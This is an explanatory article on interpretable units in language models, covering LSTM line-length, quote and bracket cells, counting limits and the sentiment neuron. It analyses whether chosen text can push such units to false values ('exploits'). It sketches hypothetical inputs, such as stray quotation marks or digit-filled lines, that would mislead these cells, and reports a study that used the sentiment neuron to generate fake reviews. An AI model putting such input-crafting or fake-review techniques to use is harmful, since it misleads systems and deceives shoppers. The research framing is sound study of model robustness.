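# Interpretable neurons in language models: line-length, bracket and sentiment units, and whether inputs can exploit them

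## Units, internal state and what it means to exploit them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the text that comes next. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Each entry in these lists is a unit, and the unit's value at a given position in a text is its activation. Some units vary with properties of the text that a person can name, such as how many characters the current line holds, whether a quotation is open, or whether a review is favourable.

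The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for such units back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986. It places in the same line of research the cells for line length, quotes and brackets that researchers picked out by hand in recurrent networks in 2015. The sentiment neuron, a unit in a recurrent model of product reviews, came soon after. If a model's output depends on one readable number, a person who can set that number by choosing the text can steer the output. Testing whether anyone can do so takes different experiments from those that show the number exists.

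### What prediction rewards

The network is trained on a single task, predicting the next character or token (a word or a piece of one) in a long text. It gives a probability to every possible next character or token, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text.

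In a text with about seventy characters, or a dozen words, per line, a model that doesn't track line length can do little better than give a newline a one-in-twelve chance after each word, and its penalty is 2.5 when the newline comes. A model that tracks the length of the current line can give the newline a nine-in-ten chance near the margin, which reduces the penalty to 0.1. Tracking whether the text is inside a quotation helps in much the same way, since a closing quotation mark is likely after a full stop in dialogue and nearly impossible after one in narration. In reviews, a model benefits from tracking something less exact, how favourable the review is. After three sentences of complaint, "I sent it back" is a better guess than "I have ordered another", so a running estimate of favourability lowers the penalty on every later sentence. The training data doesn't need labels for line lengths,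 quotations or opinions.

However, training rewards accurate predictions regardless of how the network stores the property, so a network that spreads the line length over fifty units can score as well as one that keeps it in a single cell.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one character or word at a time and carries a state of fixed size from each step to the next. The type that matters for the early cases is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It keeps a memory vector c, whose entries are the cells, and a hidden vector h, through which the rest of the network sees the cells. For one cell, the update that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give comes to this:

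cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the cell's old value is kept. The input gate i, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the new value g, between −1 and 1, is added. The output gate o sets how much of the cell's value passes to the hidden vector, after the tanh function has squeezed that value into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes all four numbers at every step from the current input (or the layer below) and the previous hidden vector.

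A programmer could set the weights of a quotation cell by hand, which Karpathy and colleagues call a simple exercise. At an opening quotation mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1 set the cell to 1. At each ordinary letter, f = 1 and i = 0 keep it at 1, which appears in the hidden vector as tanh(1), or 0.76, if the output gate is fully open. At the closing mark, f = 0 and i = 0 reset the cell to 0. The forget gate f must be very close to 1 between the marks for the cell to hold its value over long distances. After a hundred characters, the cell falls to 0.37 if f = 0.99 and to 0.00003 if f = 0.9. Whether ordinary training on real text produces such a cell is an empirical question.

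Because every gate value depends on the text, a chosen string could open the input gate at the wrong moment and write a wrong value into the cell. The network cannot reread earlier characters to correct the error, so the value persists until a later character lowers the forget gate or overwrites it.

### Transformers

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate vector for every token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its description of transformers around this vector. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds a result to it, and a final matrix turns it into scores for the next token. The residual stream has hundreds of entries, or channels, in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The layers alternate between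 attention layers, each made up of several attention heads, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes three short vectors, a query, a key and a value, from the residual stream at each position. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. Another matrix maps this sum back into the current token's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which token a head reads from is separable from what it copies from that token. A text could therefore make a head copy the wrong information either by drawing weight to the wrong token or by leaving a wrong value at the right one.

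The MLP layer works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the transformer's neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes each neuron as a pair of vectors, a key k and a value v. Unlike the keys and values in an attention head, these are fixed weights. If x is the residual stream at a position, the neuron's activation is σ(x · k), where σ is a nonlinear function, and the neuron adds that activation times v to the stream. The neuron therefore adds a multiple of the same vector each time, scaled according to how well x matches k. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an attention head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of the word "Bridge", and an MLP layer there combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

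Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single dimension of any component. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually reserves it for places where the architecture singles out individual coordinates, as the nonlinear function does in an MLP layer. The architecture doesn't single out coordinates in the residual stream. If the residual stream were rotated and all the matrices that read from or write to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to assume in advance that a single channel of the residual stream means anything, so researchers tend to look there for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many units whose total tracks a property.

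An LSTM retains information about earlier text only in its carried state. If its cells no longer record an open quotation two hundred characters into a speech, the network cannot recover that information. A transformer at the same point can attend directly to the opening quotation mark. It therefore has less need for a unit that stays on throughout the quotation, and a wrong value at one token need not persist beyond that token, though later heads may copy it onward.

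### From correlation to intervention

Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a unit represents a property, and some are much stronger than others. Correlation is the weakest. For example, a researcher colours a text by a unit's activation and sees the colour change at quotation marks. Sajjad and colleagues call this kind of inspection qualitative and subjective, and it cannot cover a whole network.

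Researchers can measure the match by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations and reporting its accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from the probe itself. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, checked for this by also training probes on random labels, one for each word, which a probe can get right only by memorising. They found that one common type of probe memorised a good deal, and that on some tasks it did better with randomly chosen units than a rival probe did with the rival's own top-ranked units. Even a probe that doesn't memorise shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

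Ablation can help show whether a model uses a unit. The researcher sets the unit to zero or to its average and measures how much worse the model performs. A clear loss is evidence that the model uses the unit, but the absence of one is hard to interpret, because other units may hold the same information and an average can hide large losses on particular kinds of input. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports on an image classifier with a unit that responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of place only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy for bedrooms and youth hostels fell by more than ten per cent. A large loss can also mislead. The rest of the network was trained with the unit present, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, and fixing the unit at zero may break things that have little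 to do with the property being studied.

Intervention is the most demanding of the four. The researcher overwrites the activation with a chosen value and checks that the output changes as predicted. This can reveal effects that ablation misses. Antverg and Belinkov tried both methods on the fifty units they had ranked as most sensitive to grammatical gender in Spanish, in an early layer of a multilingual transformer. Setting the units to zero produced errors in 1 per cent of predictions, and none of these was the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting the same units towards their typical values for the other gender produced that error in 37 per cent of predictions. Total errors rose to 49 per cent, so the shift also disturbed other things.

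A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a unit in a language model trained on novels has an average activation of 0.9 inside quotation marks and 0.1 outside. It easily passes the correlation test, and a probe would do well on it too. But when a researcher sets it to zero, the model still closes quotations as before, with the same probabilities at every full stop. The unit responds to contractions and short words, which are common in speech. The model uses a second unit to track whether a quotation is open, and no later layer uses the first one to predict punctuation.

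The four tests fit on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply to this kind of work in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Correlation and probing are on the lowest rung, association. Ablation and overwriting are on the second, intervention, where the researcher changes something and watches the effect. The third rung covers counterfactuals about a single case. In their account, evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one, and even a successful intervention is evidence only about the conditions under which it was tried. One kind of intervention may also have its own side effects, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, applies six kinds to the same internal states.

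### Targeted inputs and exploits

All four tests need access to the model's internals, but an ordinary user can only give the model text. A targeted input is text that someone chooses to make a named unit or representation take a value the text does not warrant. An exploit is a targeted input that also changes the model's output in the predicted way.

The clause about what the text warrants excludes cases where a unit responds correctly, such as a glowing review that drives a sentiment unit up. Now suppose that a quotation cell treats the apostrophe in "'twas" as an opening quotation mark. A sentence that begins with "'twas" is then a targeted input, because it switches the cell on when no quotation is open. If the model then puts a closing mark after the full stop, where it would otherwise have continued the narration, the sentence is also an exploit.

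Discussions of this subject often conflate whether someone with access can overwrite the state, whether text alone can push it to a wrong value, and whether the output then follows. Showing that the state can be overwritten does not settle whether text can push it to a wrong value. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They prove that, for transformers with smooth activation functions, almost surely no prompt produces the steered state. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so the states they can reach form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has probability zero of landing exactly on another of them. Even a vector built to force one such match fails to match at the next token. They also tested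 an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, token by token, on three small open models. It worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on every steered one.

This result covers only exact matches of an entire vector, and Mishra and colleagues leave near misses to later work. An exploit needs only one unit or direction to be wrong by enough to matter, whatever the rest of the state is, so the proof doesn't rule out exploits. But it casts doubt on the habit of treating a successful overwrite as evidence that some text would do the same.

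A text may also push the unit to a wrong value without changing the output, either because the model never uses that unit or because other units outweigh it. The output can also change for an unrelated reason. In one of Mishra and colleagues' experiments, putting a long series of worked examples before the prompt produced behaviour like that of the steered model but moved the activations further from the steered state. An experimenter who wants to claim an exploit should therefore record the activation as well as the output, and preferably rerun the text with the unit restored to its warranted value to see whether the output reverts. This tests a counterfactual about one text, and according to Joshi and colleagues, the result does not carry over to other texts without a model of the mechanism.

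### Superposition

Superposition complicates all of the transformer cases. A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, or the direction that stands for it. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in several features. For example, two units can hold five features as directions spaced 72 degrees apart, provided that few of the features are active at once.

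In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, when all five features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity, with each feature absent four times in five, it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five as a pentagon. Features in the pentagon interfere with each other. A feature at full strength also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours, which a nonlinear function can filter out. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, their sum points at the feature between them. That absent feature then reads 0.62, while the two that are present read 0.19 each.

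In this way, a text with the right pair of properties could produce a false reading even though every unit works normally. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause wrong outputs, but they say it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. Some properties may be less exposed than others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, predicts superposition mainly for rare features and cleaner directions for frequent ones. Line length and open quotations matter for many of the characters a model has to predict, which may be part of why they were among the first properties found in single units.

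## Line-length, quote and bracket cells in character-level recurrent networks

In 2015 it was unclear whether training on real text would produce a quotation cell, though a programmer can write one by hand. Karpathy and colleagues at Stanford trained networks to predict one character at a time on two texts. The first was Leo Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, 3.3 million characters of English with almost no markup. The second was the source code of the Linux kernel, 6.2 million characters in which brackets, comments and indentation follow strict rules. They held back about 300,000 characters of each text for testing.

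They compared three designs: a plain recurrent network without gates, the LSTM, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with no separate memory vector. They trained each design with one, two or three layers and in several sizes. The one-layer LSTMs ranged from 64 cells and about 50,000 parameters to 512 cells and 1.3 million parameters. Training unrolled each network for 100 steps, so the weight updates from each prediction error took into account only the network's activity over the previous 100 characters at most.

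LSTMs and GRUs both clearly outperformed plain recurrent networks, but had similar losses to each other. On *War and Peace*, a three-layer GRU had the lowest loss, 1.077 per character, and the best LSTM reached 1.082, with an uncertainty of up to 0.004 on each figure. A GRU also had the lowest loss on the Linux code, 0.829 compared with 0.840 for the best LSTM. Even so, all the interpretable cells in the paper come from LSTMs.

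### The cells

Karpathy and colleagues looked for interpretable cells by colouring each character of a passage according to one cell's value of tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell starts each line at a high value and falls slowly with each character until the next newline. Other cells switch on inside quotation marks, inside strings or comments in code, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another cell's value rises as the code becomes more deeply indented.

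The same spring, Karpathy's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) showed similar units in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia's raw markup. One is active inside web addresses, and another inside the double square brackets that mark a link. The second unit switches on only after the second bracket, so he guessed that some other unit counts the brackets. A third changes roughly linearly from the start of the link to the end.

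Karpathy estimated that about 5% of the cells had an interpretable role. In a three-layer network with 512 cells per layer, that would be about 77 of 1,536 cells. His post gives no rule for deciding which cells count, so the figure depends on his judgement. He called many of his readings "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed.

Later work supports that caution. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that each input word generally changed almost every hidden unit, and that a single unit could respond strongly to a set of words. A cell that looks like a quote detector may therefore carry other information too, and other cells may carry some of the information about quotes. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive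 Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, found visual inspection limited even for GRUs with only 15 hidden units, trained to solve bracketed sums. They therefore trained probes, each to predict a quantity that the network would need if it used a particular strategy. The results suggested that the network keeps a running total and updates it at each number. Karpathy and colleagues ran no comparable test on their cells.

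### How far back the memory reaches

One of the quote cells stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Training propagated errors back only 100 characters, so the network cannot have learned directly to link the opening and closing marks of a quotation that long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones.

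The LSTM's update rule makes it plausible that a quote cell can learn from short quotations and then work on long ones. Between the opening and closing marks, the cell only has to repeat one step, which is the same however long the quotation has lasted. This works until the stored value decays too far. To keep half its value over 230 characters, the cell needs a forget gate of about 0.997. The order in which the LSTM learned also fits the suggestion, though only at short range. Its predictions at first resembled those of a network that sees one previous character, then those of networks that see two, three and four.

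The gate statistics are weaker evidence of long memory than they appear. Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was right-saturated, meaning that its value was above 0.9. Some forget gates were almost always right-saturated, and the paper describes their cells as nearly perfect integrators. However, a forget gate fixed at 0.91 would also qualify, and its cell would lose half its value about every seven characters. No forget gate stayed near zero throughout, which rules out cells that always ignore their own past. No output gate stayed always open or always shut either, so a cell's value reaches the rest of the network at some characters and not at others. The coloured passages do not show this.

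### Evidence from the predictions

The paper's other evidence comes from the networks' output. For comparison, Karpathy and colleagues built a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from counts of what followed the previous 20 characters in the training text. Its loss was 1.195 on *War and Peace* and 0.889 on Linux. The best recurrent networks had a lower loss on both, and their files were at most 11 megabytes, while the 20-gram model's was 3 gigabytes. The comparison somewhat favors the recurrent networks, because the 20-gram model used a smoothing method designed for words.

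The LSTM's gains on particular kinds of character are more informative than the totals. It had a large advantage on whitespace and brackets in the Linux data, and a distinct advantage in *War and Peace* on the newline, which comes about every 70 characters. Twenty characters of context are not enough to distinguish a line of 40 characters from one of 65, so the LSTM must keep some record of its position in the line. The countdown cell is an obvious candidate, but the result would be the same if thirty other cells kept that record and this one had no effect on the output.

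Closing braces in C code allowed a finer test because they can come tens or hundreds of characters after the opening braces they match. Karpathy and colleagues grouped closing braces by that distance and averaged the probability that each model assigned to them. At distances up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Its advantage grew until about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. Cells that leak their stored values would produce this gradual decline, but less certain predictions of block length might produce it too.

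Karpathy reports that a model trained on a mathematics textbook generated text that opened a proof and closed it as a lemma, probably because the opening was too far back. The LSTM's state also leaves out information that a reader would expect it to keep. In the 2015 paper's example, if the network fails to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appears, it almost always fails again when the name reappears a few words later. Making the network bigger corrected few errors of this kind. The largest LSTM had 26 times as many parameters as the smallest and made about 44,000 fewer errors on the test text, but a model that uses only the last nine characters could also have corrected 36,000 of those errors.

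### A countdown cell worked by hand

Two toy cells illustrate how text could affect such a mechanism. Their weights and values are invented, not taken from a trained network.

At a newline, the toy countdown has f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, which sets the cell to 1. At every other character, f = 1, i = 1/70 and g = −1, so the cell falls by 1/70 each time and reaches 0 after 70 characters. The output gate stays open, so the rest of the network receives h = tanh(c). Suppose the output layer produces either a space or a newline at the end of each word, with log-odds of 2 − 20h for a newline.

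| Characters since the newline | c | h | Chance of a newline after a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.000002 |
| 35 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.0007 |
| 60 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 100 | −0.43 | −0.40 | 0.99996 |
| 300 | −3.29 | −1.00 | above 0.999999999 |

The cell works as intended on ordinary lines. On a 300-character line, it runs past zero into values that never occurred in training on 70-character lines, and the model gives a newline a higher probability after each word. When another space comes instead, the loss is about 10 at character 100 and about 22 near character 300, while the real networks averaged about 1.1 per character. The next newline resets the cell to 1, which removes any effect of the long line.

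The long line disrupts the output, but it isn't a targeted input, because the cell's value correctly reflects the line's length. The error is in the output layer, which treats any count beyond 70 as a stronger sign of a newline. No text can give this toy cell a false value, since only a newline resets it and every other character subtracts the same amount.

A trained cell would be less uniform, because its gates depend on the current character and the whole hidden vector. Suppose that digits, which are rare in a novel, subtract 1/100 instead of 1/70. A line of 70 digits would then leave the cell at 0.30, the value that ordinary text gives after 49 characters, which should lower the probability the model assigns to a newline. That line would be a targeted input, and also an exploit if the newline probability did fall. A researcher could find such a line for a real cell by measuring the average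 step for each character and combining the characters with the smallest steps.

The real cell may leak rather than subtract, since the 2015 paper's description of a high value that slowly decays fits both mechanisms equally well. With f = 0.97 and no input between newlines, a leaking cell falls from 1 to 0.12 after 70 characters and is practically at zero after 300. It never turns negative, so on an overlong line the newline probability would level off instead of continuing to rise. Recording the cell's activation over one 300-character line would distinguish the two mechanisms.

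### A quote cell that has to toggle

The simplest quotation cell responds differently to opening and closing marks. But in plain text the straight quotation mark is the same character at both ends, so a cell that depends only on the current character and its own last value has to toggle, turning on at each mark if it was off and off if it was on.

A single LSTM cell can do this with invented weights. Let q be 1 at a quotation mark and 0 at any other character, let h be the cell's hidden value one step earlier, and let σ be the function that squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. Keep g at 1 and the output gate open, and set the other two gates as follows:

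f = σ(10 − 20q)

i = σ(−10 + 20q − 26h)

At an ordinary character, the forget gate f is almost 1 and the input gate i is almost 0, so the cell keeps its value. A cell set to 1 still holds 0.99 after 230 characters inside a quotation. At a quotation mark, f is almost 0, which erases the old value, and i depends on the cell's previous output h. If the cell was off, h = 0 and i is close to 1, so the cell is set to 1. If it was on, h = 0.76 and i is close to 0, so the cell is left at 0.

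A single stray quotation mark in a passage of narration turns this cell on. The opening mark of the next speech then turns it off and the closing mark turns it on again, so the cell is off during speech and on during narration. It stays inverted through any amount of correctly punctuated text, until a second stray mark reverses the error.

English novels conventionally contain unmatched quotation marks. When one character speaks for several paragraphs, each paragraph begins with a quotation mark, but only the last ends with one. A two-paragraph speech therefore has three marks, so the toy cell, which switches on or off at each mark, would still be on when the narration resumes. A three-paragraph speech has four marks, so the cell would correctly be off afterward, but it would also have been off throughout the second paragraph, when it should have been on.

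A leak would cause a different failure, even in text with every mark in place. The toy cell treats a mark as a closing one only if the cell's stored value is above 0.41. If f were 0.996 between marks, the value would fall below that level after about 225 characters. The cell would then treat the closing mark of a longer quotation as an opening one and invert everything that followed, so a writer could exploit it just by including a long quotation.

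Training on novels would penalise a pure toggle for these errors, and the character before each mark is a better cue. An opening mark usually follows a space or a newline, and a closing mark usually follows a comma, a full stop or other punctuation. A cell that reads the preceding character from the hidden vector can set itself to 1 at an opening mark and to 0 at a closing mark, whatever its previous value. A stray mark would still set it wrongly, but only until the next correctly placed one. But a closing mark with a space typed before it would wrongly turn this cell on.

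These are predictions, since Karpathy and colleagues do not report ablating the line, quote or bracket cells, overwriting their values, or writing text to mislead them. An experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could insert one unmatched quotation mark into a page of narration, record the quote cell through the next few speeches, and compare the probability of a closing mark after each full stop with the probability on the unaltered page. If the cell and the output both stayed inverted, the researcher could reset the cell by hand to see whether it was the cause.

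### Counting and its limits

Later researchers studied counting in LSTMs more directly, using artificial strings for which they knew the correct count at every step. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) how one cell can count. With f = 1 and i = 1, the cell adds 1 when g = 1 and subtracts 1 when g = −1. These settings are relatively easy to reach and keep during training because they lie at the ends of the gates' ranges.

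A GRU cannot count this way. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate value between −1 and 1, so it can never leave that range. According to Weiss and colleagues, a GRU can learn to count up to a limit covered in training but won't generalise well beyond it. This helps explain the GRU's slightly better result on *War and Peace*, where counting to about 70 is enough for most lines.

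They then trained LSTMs with ten cells to accept strings of n a's followed by exactly n b's, with n up to 100. The networks used specific cells to count, and they classified strings correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that, the LSTM rejected the correct string and accepted one with an extra b, and the error grew with n. A GRU trained on the same task accepted an extra b above n = 38, well within its training range.

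Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's drift to gates that do not quite reach the ends of their range. In their illustration, the counter rises by 0.99 for each a but falls by only 0.98 for each b, so each matched pair adds an error of 0.01. If the network fails once the accumulated error exceeds half a step, a first failure just after 256 pairs implies an error of about 0.002 per pair.

This comes close to an exploit, because text alone pushes a counting cell away from the true count, and the network's classification changes in the direction expected from the drift. Weiss and colleagues plotted the cells on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's that the network misclassified, and the counting is clearly visible. However, they were testing generalisation and did not restore the cell to its correct value to see whether the classification reverted.

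Drift of this size would hardly matter to a line counter, because each newline clears the error. If every step were 1 per cent too small, the count would be less than one character short at the end of a 70-character line. A bracket counter, however, returns to zero only by subtracting as much as it has added, so small errors left by each pair of brackets can build up over a long file even if the nesting never gets deep.

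In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with three hidden units on balanced strings of up to 50 parentheses. At each step, the network had to predict which characters could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. On strings of 52 to 100 characters, nine of ten networks made no mistakes and the tenth got one string in 5,000 wrong. An LSTM with a single hidden unit could also learn the task by counting up at each opening parenthesis and down at each closing one.

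The paper concludes that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting, but its longest test strings were only twice as long as its longest training strings. Results on longer inputs are mixed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) lists a 2001 LSTM that learned equal runs of a's and b's with up to 30 of each letter and generalised to 1,000 of each. It also cites 2022 work in which LSTMs made errors at lengths under 1,000. Part of the difference may come from training, since *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) found striking differences in performance between training settings.

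Counters also fail when brackets of several kinds have to nest properly, as they do in C. After "([" only a square bracket may close, and after "[(" only a round one, but separate counters for the two kinds would both be at one in either case. To choose correctly, a network must remember the order of the open brackets. When the 2019 LSTMs were tested on two kinds of nested bracket, the best of ten networks got 48 per cent of the short strings right and 1.5 per cent of the long ones. When the two kinds could interleave freely, so that counting was enough, the median network got every short string right and more than 99 per cent of the long ones.

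A network that relied only on counters could therefore be exploited through the order of brackets in its input, without extreme length or a stray character. It is unknown whether the Linux networks of 2015 had this weakness. The paper's brace test measured distance and did not separate cases in which another kind of bracket was open.

In an experiment with six kinds of bracket, six of the eight cells in one network each tracked the depth of one kind. Some units in these networks counted the total length of the string, which the task did not require. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues compare these units with units in machine translation, where Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret had reported length counting in 2016 in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*. Length is useful to a translation network because it must end its output sentence at the right point.

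Translation research also tested whether networks use individual units, which had not been tested for the character-level cells. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important units on the assumption that separately trained networks learn similar properties. They found that translation quality depended on these units, and that modifying individual activations changed translations in predictable ways. This is good evidence that single recurrent units can affect output, but the changes required access to the network's internals.

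A recurrent network can also keep an exact record without any cell or direction devoted to it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, then tried to change one remembered token by overwriting part of the final state. This worked every time in networks with 1,024 hidden units, where each position had its own set of directions, but never in networks with 48 or 64 units.

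The small networks stored tokens on top of one another in the state, each at a scale set by its position. An intervention that swapped one token for another at the right scale succeeded 83 to 87 per cent of the time. Although these networks repeated 95 to 97 per cent of the sequences perfectly, colouring text by the activation of one cell at a time would probably have revealed nothing in them.

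## The sentiment neuron in a recurrent model of product reviews

A single newline or quotation mark can set or reset the cell that tracks it, but no single character shows whether a review is favourable. A network has to estimate that from many words, and any sentence can change the answer. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next character would form such an estimate.

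The training data was 82 million Amazon product reviews written between 1996 and 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text, with no sentiment labels. In ordinary English, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (Krause, Murray and colleagues, 2016) introduced this design. An ordinary LSTM applies the same weights to its previous hidden vector whatever the current character is, but in the multiplicative version those weights in effect depend on the character, so each possible input has its own transition from one state to the next.

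One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to always giving the correct next byte a probability of 0.46.

### How a classifier exposed one unit

To find out what the state contained, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the trained network and recorded tanh(c) for each of the 4,096 cells after the last character. They then kept the network fixed and trained a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, to predict each review's label from those values.

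This classifier was right 91.8 per cent of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The previous best, an ensemble of 30 models, had scored 90.2 per cent. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 232 labelled sentences to match the ensemble, which had trained on 6,920.

Such efficiency suggested that only a few of the 4,096 inputs mattered, and the classifier's L1 penalty made them easy to find. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of all the weights to the classifier's loss, which drives most weights to zero. Suppose that one unit has a value of +1 after favourable reviews and −1 after unfavourable ones, while a hundred others have values of +0.1 and −0.1. To reach a score of +2 or −2, the classifier can put a weight of 2 on the strong unit, for a penalty of 2, or a weight of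 0.2 on each weak unit, for a total penalty of 20, so it uses the strong unit alone. An L2 penalty adds up squared weights, so either choice gives a penalty of 4. Getting half the score from the strong unit and half from the weak ones gives a penalty of only 2, so the weight spreads out. One large weight under L1 is therefore good evidence that a unit is strong, but it doesn't show that the other units are uninformative.

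One unit stood out because its final values on IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, fell into two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A threshold on its value classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

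Rakesh Chada, a developer who experimented with the released weights, got a similar result on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. In his blog post, *Sentiment Neuron* (Chada, 2017), he identifies the unit as number 2388. He classified a review as favourable whenever the unit was above zero, which gave 93.67 per cent accuracy without any labels. His best classifier using all the units reached 94.86 per cent.

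The unit's value changes as the model reads the text. It shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and often again at the end of a sentence. OpenAI reports that in the phrase "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls by more at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The unit therefore seems to respond to more than single words.

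However, all these tests used reviews. The full representation did poorly at judging how closely related two image captions are, which Radford and colleagues attribute to training only on product reviews. A unit that tracks sentiment in reviews could track something else in other text, a problem that researchers studying transformers later called an interpretability illusion.

### Steering the reviews the model writes

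Radford and colleagues also had the model generate reviews with the unit fixed at +1 or −1 at every step. With the unit at +1, the samples include "Best hammock ever!" and a recommendation for a pair of trousers. With the unit at −1, they include "A waste of time and money" and a complaint that the items didn't fit.

Three of the five negative samples that Radford and colleagues printed begin with praise. One opens with "Great little item" and then complains that it is hard to fit to a crib. Another starts "great product but no seller" and then calls the product broken. They suggest that the training data may be responsible, since it contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The same imbalance makes the positive samples weak evidence, because a model trained on these reviews would probably write mostly favourable ones anyway. The paper does not report how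 many samples were favourable or unfavourable, either with the unit fixed or with it left alone.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues measured the effect in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), a study of how easily someone could flood a shopping site with fake reviews. They had a 4,096-unit multiplicative LSTM write 20 new reviews after each of 1,000 real Amazon reviews and 1,000 real Yelp reviews. In a second condition, they fixed the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1 to specify the sentiment. A separate classifier, about 96 per cent accurate on real reviews, then judged whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original.

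On Amazon reviews, fixing the unit raised the share that kept the original sentiment from 63.2 to 70.7 per cent. On Yelp reviews it made no clear difference (71.0 per cent before and 70.1 after). The standard errors were between 0.7 and 1.3 points, so the effect on Amazon reviews was real. But about three reviews in ten still came out with the wrong sentiment while the unit was held at the intended value, which makes it a much less reliable control than the "direct dial" OpenAI described.

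The comparison may understate the unit's influence. The model had just read a review with the desired sentiment, so the unit may often have been near the right value already, and fixing it there would change little. A stronger test would set the unit to the opposite of the original review's sentiment. Chada tried something close to this by starting the text with "I can't" and holding the unit positive. One continuation was "I can't wait to try the other flavors", but another was "I can't believe I bought this book." Fixing another unit, 801, at −1 produced a rave review of a film. These are single samples, but they suggest that the model's tone depends on more than one unit.

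People had trouble telling the generated reviews from real ones. Adelani and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the real review out of four, a task where guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The volunteers succeeded 29.1 per cent of the time when the other three were Amazon reviews generated with the unit fixed, and 26.7 per cent of the time when they were generated Yelp reviews.

### What the other units contain

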